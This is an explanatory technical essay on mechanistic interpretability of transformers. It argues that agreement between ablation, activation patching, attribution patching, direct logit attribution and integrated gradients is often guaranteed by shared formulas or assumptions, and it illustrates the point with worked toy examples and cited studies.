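# How much evidence agreement between interpretability methods gives when the methods share assumptions

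## The three methods and the question their agreement raises

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work on language models starts by searching for the parts that matter to a task, and researchers have several ways of scoring a part's importance. Ablation removes the part and measures how much worse the model does. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate that drop in performance without removing the part. Direct logit attribution measures how strongly the part's own output favours the right answer. When these methods pick out the same part, researchers often treat the agreement as confirmation that the part does what they think it does. But the methods share formulas, prompts and measures of success, and methods that rely on the same assumption can all be wrong when it fails.

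### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. The stream starts as an encoding of the token, and the model's layers add to it in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP layer computes a vector from the stream's current contents and adds it to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the initial encoding plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far.

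*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this running sum central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from single components. A component can be an attention head, an MLP layer or one neuron in an MLP layer, and its activation is its output in a particular run. The sum is slightly idealised because transformers also rescale the stream before each part uses it. The survey omits this step from its equations on the grounds that, for a fixed input, it mostly reweights the contributions.

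After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix of output weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called its logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Researchers usually care about the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) explains that this difference equals the dot product of the final stream with a fixed direction, the output weights of the correct token minus those of the wrong one.

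A common example is indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues studied in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. The model receives a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives a good reason for using this difference instead of Mary's logit alone. Any part of the model that only recognises that a name should come next ought to raise both logits about equally, so its effect cancels out.

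Several of the methods also need a second prompt, made by altering the original. The original is called the clean prompt and the second the altered prompt ("corrupted" in much of the literature). For the example above, the altered prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the answer to "John". Only the repeated name has changed, so any difference between a component's activations on the two prompts comes from that change. Other alterations reveal other aspects of the model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several for this task, including swapping the order of the names and replacing all the names, and warns that a patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts.

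### How researchers run the methods

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and records the logit difference, then runs it again with the component's activation replaced by a baseline value and the rest of the model computing as usual. The component's score is the fall in the logit difference. Zero ablation uses zeros as the baseline. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral activation. Resampled ablation uses the component's activation from another prompt. Because the model produced this activation, it tends to push the later layers less far out of their normal range than zeros or an average would.

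Activation patching is ablation that uses the component's activation on the matched altered prompt as the baseline. The researcher runs the altered prompt and saves the activations, then runs the clean prompt with one saved activation swapped in. If swapping in a head's activation from the "Mary gave" sentence lowers the model's probability for "Mary", that head carries information that depends on which name repeats.

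Patching can also go the other way, by placing a clean activation into the altered run and measuring how much of the original answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call the clean-run version noising and the reverse denoising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising shows whether the model needs a component to maintain the behaviour, while denoising shows whether restoring that component is enough to bring the behaviour back. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. Readers therefore need to know the direction to interpret a patching result.

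Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces all these separate interventions with an estimate. The researcher runs both prompts, saves every activation, and then runs one backward pass to compute the gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as each number in each activation changes. To estimate the effect of patching a component, the researcher multiplies its gradient by the difference between its two saved activations, number by number, and adds up the products. The estimate is exact only if the rest of the model responds linearly to the swap. Nanda takes the gradient on the altered prompt, which approximates denoising. Taking it on the clean prompt would approximate noising instead.

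Direct logit attribution takes the vector that a component added to the stream at the final position and computes its dot product with the logit-difference direction. Because the stream is a sum, the result is the component's own share of the logit difference, provided the rescaling is held fixed. The method requires no intervention and, in its basic form, no second prompt. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the same projection to a model that places digits in a grid, and finds heads that lower the logit of a digit already present in their column and raise the logits of missing digits. It also reports mean ablations of these heads, which are commonly paired with direct logit attribution.

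The methods need very different amounts of computation. Ablation and activation patching need a separate forward pass for every component on every prompt, so scoring the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a single sentence takes 144 runs, plus those for the clean result and the baseline. Direct logit attribution scores all the heads in one run. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching does the same sweep with the computation of about four forward passes, some 30,000 times less.

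Researchers therefore screen with the methods that need less compute. Testing every neuron would otherwise take too long, and the thousands of components that do nothing don't need exact scores. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then checking the highest scorers with activation patching. In this role, overlooking a component does more harm than a false alarm, because the follow-up catches false alarms but is never run on the components the screen missed.

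### What the scores mean

An importance score is a method's estimate of how far the logit difference falls when one removes a component's contribution. A positive score means the component supports the correct answer, and a negative score means it works against that answer. Barez and colleagues use the same sign convention, defining the effect of an intervention as the original output measure minus the measure after replacement. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also subtracts the logit after ablation from the logit before it. Negative scores can themselves be findings, as in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), which sorts attention heads by whether they support or suppress the answer.

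Papers use different sign conventions, though. Some report the change after patching, which reverses the sign. Others drop the sign, as Bhattacharyya and Wein do when they rank connections between components by the absolute value of their attribution scores. Two methods can agree perfectly on absolute values but disagree about whether a component helps or hurts.

A second difference is which effect a score describes. A component's direct effect is the change in output when later components are held fixed, so it counts only what the component itself adds to the final sum. The total effect is the change when later components can respond. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later MLP layer adds another 1 in response to the head's output. The direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 3. If the later layer instead subtracted 1.5, the direct effect would still be 2, but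 the total effect would be 0.5. Direct logit attribution describes direct effects. Ablation and activation patching measure total effects as long as the later layers run normally, and attribution patching estimates total effects because its gradient passes through those layers.

*reward-lens* (2026) finds little agreement between direct attribution and patching in reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers and so output a reward instead of a logit difference. For one pair of answers in each of six categories, it ranks 64 components by the size of their direct attribution and by the size of their patching effect. None of the six rank correlations is above 0.3, and three are negative, including the only two that are statistically significant. Late MLP layers rank highest by attribution but have almost no patching effect.

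Even two methods that estimate the same total effect can disagree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, attribution patching and activation patching correlate at 0.95. In another, attribution patching predicts that changing direction words will have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect is negative. Because these methods can disagree, their agreement is informative, but it is hard to say what it shows.

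### Agreement offered as confirmation

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full example in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, that settle choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Activation patching on 71 pairs of prompts with explicit time horizons ranked attention in layer 24 first, followed by attention in layer 21 and the MLPs in layers 35 and 31. They had already run a variant of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs, but on different prompts. To separate the effect of the method from that of the prompts, they ran it again on the prompts used for activation patching. It picked out much the same places: attention in layers 21 to 24, the MLPs in layers 31 and 35, and the middle-to-late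 residual stream.

From this match they conclude that "both approaches recover the same underlying circuit" (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour). The five lines of evidence for their broader conclusion also include linear probes (simple classifiers that predict a concept from the activations) and a separate task of classifying goals as short-term or long-term. They argue that because these lines of evidence approach the question differently, their agreement strongly suggests real structure in the model, and that the localisation is not an artifact of any one method.

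The study is more careful than the quoted sentence. It uses its first round of attribution scores only to narrow the search and relies on activation patching for causal claims. It also reports where the methods disagree. The classification task points mainly to MLP layers in the first half of the network, outside the region that the other four lines of evidence share. The attention part of layer 24 appears in all four analyses that use attribution or patching, across three styles of prompt, which is better evidence than one style could provide.

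Still, the matched comparison does not fully support the inference drawn from it. Using identical prompts was the right way to test whether the change of method makes a difference, but it also means that both methods miss any distinction the prompts fail to isolate. Suppose the middle layers only carry the model's choice between option a and option b, whatever the choice is about. Swapping in an activation from a prompt with the opposite choice would change the answer, the gradient would reflect the same dependence, and both methods would mark those layers as important for temporal preference. The paper raises a similar possibility when it compares the preference task with the classification task, which is that the two may share a decision readout rather than a representation of time, but it leaves this to future work.

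*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) finds an even closer match and draws a narrower conclusion from it. It compares attribution patching with full activation patching across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, on the same trials. The effects correlate at 0.983, and the 20 highest-scoring heads overlap by 95 per cent. The paper infers that attribution patching is an efficient way to select heads in that setting. To learn how the selected heads affect behaviour, it uses a separate experiment that removes growing sets of heads on clean prompts. The correlation supports the inference about selecting heads well, because it shows that attribution patching closely estimates the results of full activation patching. Barez and colleagues use such correlations in the same way when they propose them as a measure of an attribution method's accuracy. The correlation does not show whether full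 activation patching itself supports a claim about a component.

### Would the methods agree anyway?

Agreement between methods is meant to provide what psychologists call convergent validity, which is support for a measurement from its agreement with different measurements of the same thing. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske built this idea into a formal test in 1959. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that each measurement has its own errors, so what several measurements have in common should reflect the thing measured. This reasoning depends on the errors being different. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which adapts Campbell and Fiske's test to AI benchmarks, notes that the original test also checks whether measurements of different things correlate more than they should because they use the same method. For example, two questionnaires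 with the same leading question will agree mostly because of that question.

For claims about components, then, the test is whether the methods would still have agreed if the claim were false.

Suppose a head in GPT-2 small raises the logit of whichever name comes first in the sentence. A researcher believes that the head identifies the indirect object, and tests it only on sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Because the head raises the logit of "Mary", zero ablation lowers the logit difference and direct logit attribution gives a positive score. The activation patching result depends on the altered prompt. If the second half becomes "Mary gave a drink to", the head still raises the logit of "Mary", so its activation hardly changes and its score is near zero, which should make the researcher doubt that explanation. But if the altered prompt is "When Alice and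 Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", the substituted activation raises the logit of "Alice" instead of "Mary", and activation patching agrees with the other two methods. Attribution patching will probably agree too, because it uses the same two activations.

Every score in that second case is accurate, since the head does support the right answer on those sentences. But the claim about what the head does is false, and running more methods on the same prompts would not reveal the error. Testing a sentence that begins "When John and Mary" would expose it, because the head favours the wrong name there.

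Nanda defends attribution patching by arguing that it "mostly breaks in the contexts where activation patching also breaks". This overlap makes it a good screening tool, since little is lost by screening first, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants one method to confirm the other, because the two are least likely to disagree where the first is wrong. Some agreements do not depend on the model at all. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that the match between integrated gradients, a relative of attribution patching, and mean ablation is a mathematical identity.

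Papers rarely lay out what their methods take for granted. *Position* (2026), which argues that mechanistic interpretability should disclose the assumptions behind its causal claims, audited ten papers closely and then a larger set from their abstracts, and found no section devoted to such assumptions. Ablation, attribution patching and direct logit attribution may have six of them in common, though not every pair of methods shares all six:

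- Linearity: the score treats some or all of the model as responding in proportion to a change in the component.
- Baseline: the same stand-in value, such as zero or the activation from one altered prompt, defines what removing the component means.
- One component at a time: single tests generally cannot show whether an effect carries over when other components change too, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues.
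- Output measure: every score refers to the same logit difference, with the same wrong answer.
- Prompts: every score comes from the same sentences, with whatever regularities they happen to contain.
- Choice of unit: every method scores the same heads, layers or neurons, even if the mechanism spans several of them or occupies only part of one.

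## Checking whether the agreement was guaranteed by the formulas

Some pairs of methods cannot disagree, and a reader can identify them from their formulas without access to the model. If one formula can be rewritten as the other using algebra, the scores will match whatever the model has learned, so the match is no evidence about the component.

### The methods as formulas

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt, and let b be the baseline that replaces it. Both are usually long lists of numbers, but the examples below use single numbers. Let M(a) be the logit difference in the clean run as a function of this one activation, with later components free to respond. Two of the scores are then:

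- Ablation: M(a) − M(b)
- Attribution patching: (a − b) · ∇M(a)

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient at the actual activation, and the dot is the dot product. If b comes from the matched altered prompt, the first line describes activation patching. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) writes both formulas as the change after replacement, which reverses their sign.

For direct logit attribution, let w be the logit-difference direction divided by the clean run's normalisation factor, the number by which the model divides the final stream to rescale it. The score is:

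- Direct logit attribution: w · a

Because the stream is a sum, M splits into the component's own term and everything else: M(a) = w · a + R(a). The remainder R(a) contains what all the other components contribute, including later ones whose output depends on a. With the normalisation factor fixed, the first two formulas become:

- Ablation: w · (a − b) + R(a) − R(b)
- Attribution patching: w · (a − b) + (a − b) · ∇R(a)

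Direct logit attribution ignores the remainder. Ablation measures how much the remainder changes, and attribution patching estimates that change from the remainder's slope at *a*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives the same relation for whole layers. If the normalisation factor is fixed and the baseline is zero, projecting a layer's output through the output weights gives exactly the layer's direct effect.

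### Attribution patching estimates the ablation result

Attribution patching estimates M at b by extending the tangent to M at a, which is a first-order Taylor expansion. The first term it leaves out is ½(a − b)ᵀH(a − b), where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts that the error will be largest where this quadratic term dominates.

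When attribution patching and ablation agree, M is close to a straight line between b and a. This fact about the model justifies using attribution patching, which takes less compute, on similar components. But attribution patching only estimates the effect that ablation measures, so agreement confirms the approximation without adding a second finding about the component.

When attribution patching disagrees with activation patching, researchers already trust activation patching, which gives the exact result. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) calls the gap a residual and tries to shrink it. Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, grades variants of attribution patching by their correlation with activation patching. Kramár and colleagues screen with attribution patching, as Nanda recommends, and use the exact results to filter out false positives. If researchers would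 discard an estimate that conflicted with the exact result, they can't count a matching estimate as extra support.

Comparing the two methods can still reveal a coding error. If the methods ran on different prompts, as in the first comparison by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, their agreement also suggests that the result holds across both sets of prompts. But that evidence comes from changing the prompts rather than from using a second method, and running activation patching on both sets would provide it more directly.

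### When all three scores coincide

Suppose nothing nonlinear lies between the component and the output. In a transformer, every later head and MLP layer is nonlinear, so no later component can respond to a. The remainder R is then constant, so R(a) equals R(b), the slope of R is zero, and both ablation and attribution patching reduce to w · (a − b). If the baseline b is also zero, both equal w · a, which is the direct logit attribution score.

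Suppose M = 0.5a and a = 4. Direct logit attribution gives 0.5 × 4 = 2. Zero ablation lowers M from 2 to 0, a fall of 2. The slope is 0.5 everywhere, so attribution patching gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. A paper could report that three methods agree perfectly, even though all three computed the same quantity, 0.5a.

With another baseline, direct logit attribution differs from the other two by w · b, the direct contribution of the replacement value. McGrath and colleagues think this term is usually negligible for resampled ablation with well-chosen source prompts, because the substituted activation should not favour the original answer.

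These conditions nearly hold in a model's last layers. Only the final normalisation and the output weights follow the last MLP layer. The heads in the last layer usually have one MLP layer after them, or none in models that run heads and MLP in parallel. Agreement between the methods in these late layers gives almost no evidence, yet it is also easiest to find there. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that direct and ablation scores correlated poorly in all but the late layers. A researcher who picks out the components on which the methods agree will tend to pick late ones, whether or not the explanation offered for them is right.

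The two methods can still disagree because removing a component changes the size of the stream, and therefore the normalisation factor. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement in GPT-2 small. For every head, on 1,000 text sequences, they compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The average gap was 49 per cent of the average size of the direct effect. The gap fell to exactly zero in a version of the model they fine-tuned with a fixed scaling in place of the normalisation, where they write that the two methods are mathematically equivalent.

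A change of scale alone can produce a gap as large as 49 per cent, because a single head contributes little compared with the total. Suppose a head adds 0.2 to a logit and the rest of the model adds 10. If removing the head shrinks the normalisation factor by 1 per cent, the other contributions grow to about 10.1. The logit falls from 10.2 to 10.1, so the direct effect is 0.1, half the 0.2 that direct logit attribution gives. Researchers can remove this difference and restore the identity by holding the factor fixed during the ablation too.

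Some papers draw a suitably narrow conclusion from this type of agreement. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year. It projects the outputs of neurons in the second-to-last MLP layer through the output weights, then repeats the analysis by patching only the neurons' direct paths. The results differ only in magnitude, and the paper concludes that the projection reflected the neurons' direct effects.

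In the middle of a model the three scores can differ, but with a zero baseline they all include the term w · a. They will therefore tend to correlate across components even if the later layers' response is unrelated to that term. If changes in the remainder were uncorrelated with the direct terms and had the same variance across components, direct logit attribution and ablation would still correlate at about 0.71. So even a fairly high correlation between these two methods is weak evidence that later layers leave the direct effects intact.

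### How one later unit separates the scores

Adding a single neuron in a later MLP layer that takes the component's output as input and lowers M gives M = 0.5a − ReLU(0.4a − 1). ReLU, a common nonlinearity, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the neuron is active only when a is above 2.5. At a = 4 it subtracts 0.6, so M is 1.4. At a = 0 it is inactive and M is 0.

| Method, with a zero baseline | M = 0.5a | M = 0.5a − ReLU(0.4a − 1) | Calculation for the second model |
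|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 4 |
| Zero ablation | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 − 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 0.4 | (0.5 − 0.4) × 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 |

Direct logit attribution leaves out the later neuron. Attribution patching includes it but uses its slope at a = 4, as if the neuron stayed on down to a = 0. It therefore attributes 1.6 of suppression to the component, when the neuron subtracts only 0.6. Integrated gradients, the fourth method in the table, adds up the slope from a = 0 to a = 4 and gets the same answer as ablation.

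Small changes in procedure create or destroy agreement here. If the researcher instead takes the gradient at the baseline, as in Nanda's denoising version, the neuron is off, the slope is 0.5, and attribution patching gives 2. This result exactly matches direct logit attribution, but both methods miss the neuron's effect, and removing the component actually lowers M by 1.4.

With a baseline of 3, the neuron is on at both 3 and 4. M falls from 1.4 to 1.3, so ablation gives 0.1, and attribution patching gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The exact match shows that M is linear between 3 and 4, but it doesn't show that attribution patching would be off by a full point with a baseline of zero.

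### Integrated gradients along one component's path is ablation

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to score the inputs of a network, such as pixels or words. Applied to a single component, it averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual activation and multiplies the average by the difference between them:

- Integrated gradients: (a − b) · ∫₀¹ ∇M(b + t(a − b)) dt

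This score equals the ablation score. Let g(t) = M(b + t(a − b)) be the output when the activation has moved a fraction t of the way from b to a. By the chain rule, g changes at the rate (a − b) · ∇M(b + t(a − b)), which is what the formula integrates. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so the score is g(1) − g(0) = M(a) − M(b), which is the ablation score for the same baseline. Kinks like the one in ReLU don't affect this result, because the slope is undefined only at isolated points.

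The proof does not depend on what the model has learned, so the same equality would hold in a network with random weights.

Researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, which leaves a small error. In the ReLU example, a sum over ten evenly spaced midpoints gives 1.36 instead of 1.4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such formulas, puts the usual number of steps between 20 and 300.

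The identity was already known. The 2017 paper proves completeness, the property that the scores of all the inputs add up to the total change in output. It also states that if the baseline differs from the input in only one variable, that variable's score must equal the whole change. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) rewrites the effect of zeroing one input as that input times its average gradient, with the average taken as that input alone moves between zero and its final value.

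The words "it alone" matter because many versions of integrated gradients change several things at once. Suppose M is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. Zeroing either one lowers M from 6 to 0, so each has an ablation score of 6. If integrated gradients moves both activations together from zero, it gives each a score of 3. Those scores add up to 6, as completeness requires, but neither equals the ablation score. Ancona and colleagues found this kind of difference in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Integrated gradients over the whole image gave high scores to the background in the middle, while removing pixels one at a time did not.

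A reader therefore has to find out which path a paper used. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) moves an activation from zero to its actual value and recomputes the output at each step. The identity applies to each activation if they move one at a time, but only to the layer's total if a whole layer's activations move together to save computation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) instead moves the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model) and lets every component compute its response. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes both versions and names the choice of what to move as the key difference between them. When the embeddings move, the formulas no longer guarantee that a component's score equals its ablation score.

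The methods also have to use the same baseline. In the ReLU example, integrated gradients from a baseline of 3 gives 0.1, while ablation to zero gives 1.4. *FlyHack* (2026) tested such mismatches in a model of vision whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between real neurons. It compared attribution scores with the measured effect of replacing each connection separately. Important connections ranked highly whichever baseline the attribution method used, but the estimated effect sizes were closer to the measured ones when the baselines matched.

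### A test that could not fail and one that did

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* contains a clear example of a guaranteed agreement. Its author meant the test to be demanding, but then recognised that no model could fail it. The study describes how a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters keeps track of nested brackets, and the author set pass marks in advance for checking this description. Two of them require a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of replacing each of ten components with its average activation. These are effects on the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, rather than on a logit difference.

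The author originally planned to make the predictions with attribution patching. Across five training runs, their correlations with the measured effects were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. The author then switched to integrated gradients with 32 steps, moving only the target component, and every correlation rose above 0.9995. The paper calls this a "tautological pass" and keeps the figures only as a check on the numerical code. Setting the threshold before the analysis normally protects a test from wishful reinterpretation, but it gave no protection here.

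The same comparison on Pythia-70m, a small public language model, gave a correlation of 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients. The 0.05 is a rough estimate because the comparison covers only the model's six layers and eight short passages of text. The 0.98 follows from the identity, apart from the error from approximating the integral with 32 steps.

The paper recommends integrated gradients as the default way to predict the effects of patching, but this has little practical use for single components. Integrated gradients with 32 steps takes 32 forward and backward passes per component, while ablation gives the exact effect in one forward pass.

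The author explains the poor results for attribution patching by noting that gradients are small and noisy once training has converged, so the curvature that the method ignores dominates. Using loss as the output measure probably contributed too. Training adjusts a component's output weights until scaling them slightly up or down no longer reduces the average loss. With a zero baseline, attribution patching extrapolates from the effect of this slight scaling, so its average score on the training data should be close to zero even for components whose removal would greatly increase the loss. The study used a mean baseline, for which the average need not be so close to zero. Because training does not minimise a logit difference, these correlations may be a poor guide to how well attribution patching performs when that is the output measure.

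The study also ran a comparison in which the identity did not guarantee a match, because the prediction came from one network and the measurement from another. It used the component effects from the first training run to predict the effects of mean ablation in the other four, after aligning the models' weights as closely as possible. The correlations were 0.69, 0.54, 0.63 and 0.52, far below 0.99. The paper lists these figures under two of its pass marks but explains that they are a single measurement, so they count as four results, not eight.

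Three of the four other models passed the study's test for matching behaviour, so the failure suggests that networks can perform the same task while relying on their components to different degrees. The description of the first model could still be correct even if it does not carry over to the others.

### Earlier cases of methods that agreed by construction

The same problem arose in research that explained image classifiers by scoring pixels. Ancona and colleagues started from the observation that different gradient methods produced surprisingly similar heatmaps, and proved that some of the methods were the same calculation under common conditions. One of these, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. The variant they analysed equals the gradient times the input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs.

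They also proved that all the methods they compared, including removing one input at a time, coincide when a model behaves linearly. This happened in practice with a shallow network that judged whether film reviews were positive, because each word contributed almost independently of the others. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) later showed that another popular method, DeepLIFT with its Rescale rule, is integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. Treating matching heatmaps from these methods as separate confirmations would therefore count the same calculation more than once.

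### A rule for sorting agreements

If the formulas for both scores are equal when written in terms of the same M, a and b, the agreement is guaranteed. This agreement can show that the code works and that the number of steps was large enough, but it should not change anyone's confidence in a claim about the component.

If the formulas differ, a reader can check whether they become equal under some condition, such as a linear response or a constant normalisation factor. When one or both methods assume that condition, the agreement is expected if the assumption holds. The agreement then supports the assumption for that component, on those prompts and with that baseline.

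In the remaining cases, the methods could have disagreed, because neither the algebra nor an assumption built into the methods would produce a match if the claim were false. A researcher who puts an agreement in this category should be able to say in advance what disagreement a false claim would produce.

| The two results that agree | What could make them differ | Type of agreement |
|---|---|---|
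| Integrated gradients along one component's path, and ablation to the same baseline | Too few steps, or a coding error | Guaranteed |
| Direct logit attribution and zero ablation of the last MLP layer, with the normalisation factor fixed | A coding error | Guaranteed |
| The same pair, with the factor recomputed after ablation | A change in the size of the stream | Expected if the factor barely changes |
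| Attribution patching and ablation, with the same prompts and baseline | Curvature between the baseline and the actual activation | Expected if the response is linear |
| Direct logit attribution and zero ablation of a head in a middle layer | Responses in later layers | Expected if later layers do not respond |
| A head's ablation scores on sentences with the two names in either order | The head follows the order of the names and not their roles | Able to fail |
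| Component effects in two separately trained models | The models rely on different components | Able to fail |

Whether agreement tests a claim depends on the claim as well as on the methods. Agreement between direct logit attribution and zero ablation can test the claim that a middle-layer head acts directly on the output, because a large response in later layers would make the scores differ. The same agreement doesn't test whether the head identifies the indirect object, because the scores would also match for a head that favours the first name.

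## Testing the linear approximation

Of these three methods, only ablation runs the layers after a component in full. Attribution patching replaces those layers with a linear approximation, and direct logit attribution leaves them out, so a nonlinear response can cause errors in both, sometimes of the same size.

Suppose a later neuron switches on only when the component's output a falls below 2.5, so that M = 0.5a + ReLU(1 − 0.4a). At a = 4 the neuron is off and M is 2. Setting a to zero turns the neuron on, so M falls only to 1. Zero ablation therefore gives a score of 1, while attribution patching and direct logit attribution both give 2. The last two methods agree because the neuron's slope is zero at a = 4, which shows only that the neuron doesn't respond to small changes in the component.

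Comparing either attribution patching or direct logit attribution with ablation would expose the discrepancy, but the comparison with attribution patching is a cleaner test of linearity. If the prompts, baseline and output measure match, only a nonlinear response or a coding error can make attribution patching and ablation give different results. Direct logit attribution can differ from ablation even when the later layers respond linearly.

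### Half the curvature plus a remainder

Let δ = b − a be the change that ablation makes to the activation. When the activation has moved a fraction t of the way from a to b, the output is g(t) = M(a + tδ). At the start of this path the slope of g is δ · ∇M(a) and its curvature is δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Taylor's theorem gives:

- M(b) = M(a) + δ · ∇M(a) + ½δᵀHδ + Φ

Here Φ is whatever the first three terms leave over. The ablation score is M(a) − M(b) and the attribution patching score is −δ · ∇M(a), so the gap between them is:

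- Ablation − attribution patching = −½δᵀHδ − Φ

*When Attribution Patching Lies* bounds the remainder by assuming that H changes no faster than some rate L along the path. After a fraction t of the path, the curvature of g has changed by at most Lt‖δ‖³, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The remainder Φ is the integral of this change from t = 0 to 1, weighted by 1 − t. Since the integral of t(1 − t) over that range is 1/6, |Φ| is at most L‖δ‖³/6.

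Doubling the change in an activation therefore doubles the attribution patching score, but multiplies the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight. This fits what Nanda reported when introducing the method: it works decently for small activations such as head outputs and badly for large ones such as the whole residual stream. *When Attribution Patching Lies* measured median errors of 4 to 7 per cent for attention heads in four models, and of 42 and 45 per cent for the residual stream in two of them.

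The estimate's accuracy also depends on where the researcher takes the gradient. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same effect as patching it just after, but the gradient estimates of that effect differ. In the same study, the median error was 33 to 35 per cent before the function and 4 to 6 per cent after it, because the earlier estimate also treats the curved activation function as a straight line.

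### A saturated attention weight

Attention is more sharply nonlinear. An attention head computes a score for every earlier token, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the sum of the results to get attention weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, scored 6 and 0, the first gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 1), or about 0.998.

If the altered prompt instead lowers the first score by 8, to −2, the weight drops to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The head has moved most of its attention to the other token, but attribution patching predicts a change of only −0.02, because the slope of the weight at a score of 6 is 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025. Adding the curvature term improves the estimate only to −0.10, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point and steepens only as the score approaches 0.

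Taking the gradient at the altered prompt instead gives −0.84, which is close to the true change. With one more backward pass, a researcher can therefore compute the attribution patching estimate at both prompts and treat a large disagreement as proof that the response is nonlinear. Agreement is weaker evidence that the response is linear, because both estimates can be wrong in the same way. If the score fell from 4 to −4, both slopes would be 0.018 and both estimates would be −0.14, but the true change would be −0.96.

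### Why important components go missing

Kramár and colleagues found that saturated attention was a common reason attribution patching overlooked components. They separately scored queries and keys, the two vectors a head uses to compute an attention score. The query comes from the current position and the key from the earlier token. In Pythia-12B, a public language model with 12 billion parameters, many of the queries and keys that attribution patching ranked far too low greatly changed the attention weights when replaced.

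Their remedy is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. In the example above, the method would multiply the true change in the attention weight, −0.88, by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The method does not correct errors caused by later nonlinearities.

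The other cause they identify is cancellation. When two large effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can be large relative to their sum. Suppose a component directly adds 2 to the logit difference and later layers subtract 1.9 in response, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the later response by 5 per cent, the estimated total is 2 − 1.995 = 0.005, a twentieth of the true effect.

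GradDrop is designed to catch such components. It blocks the gradient through one layer, recomputes all the scores, repeats this for every layer and averages the absolute values. If the later response in the example passes through a single layer of a twelve-layer model, one of the repetitions gives a score of 2 and the average is about 0.19. That is high enough for a researcher to notice the component, but it is nearly twice the true total effect. GradDrop scores are useful for deciding which components to check, but they shouldn't be compared with ablation results as if both estimated the same quantity.

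The evidence for cancellation is suggestive. Kramár and colleagues looked at the three worst misses among neurons that GradDrop repaired. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is what would happen if later layers cancelled most of the neuron's contribution. The third had no direct effect, so only cancellation between indirect routes could explain it. Kramár and colleagues also found that cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

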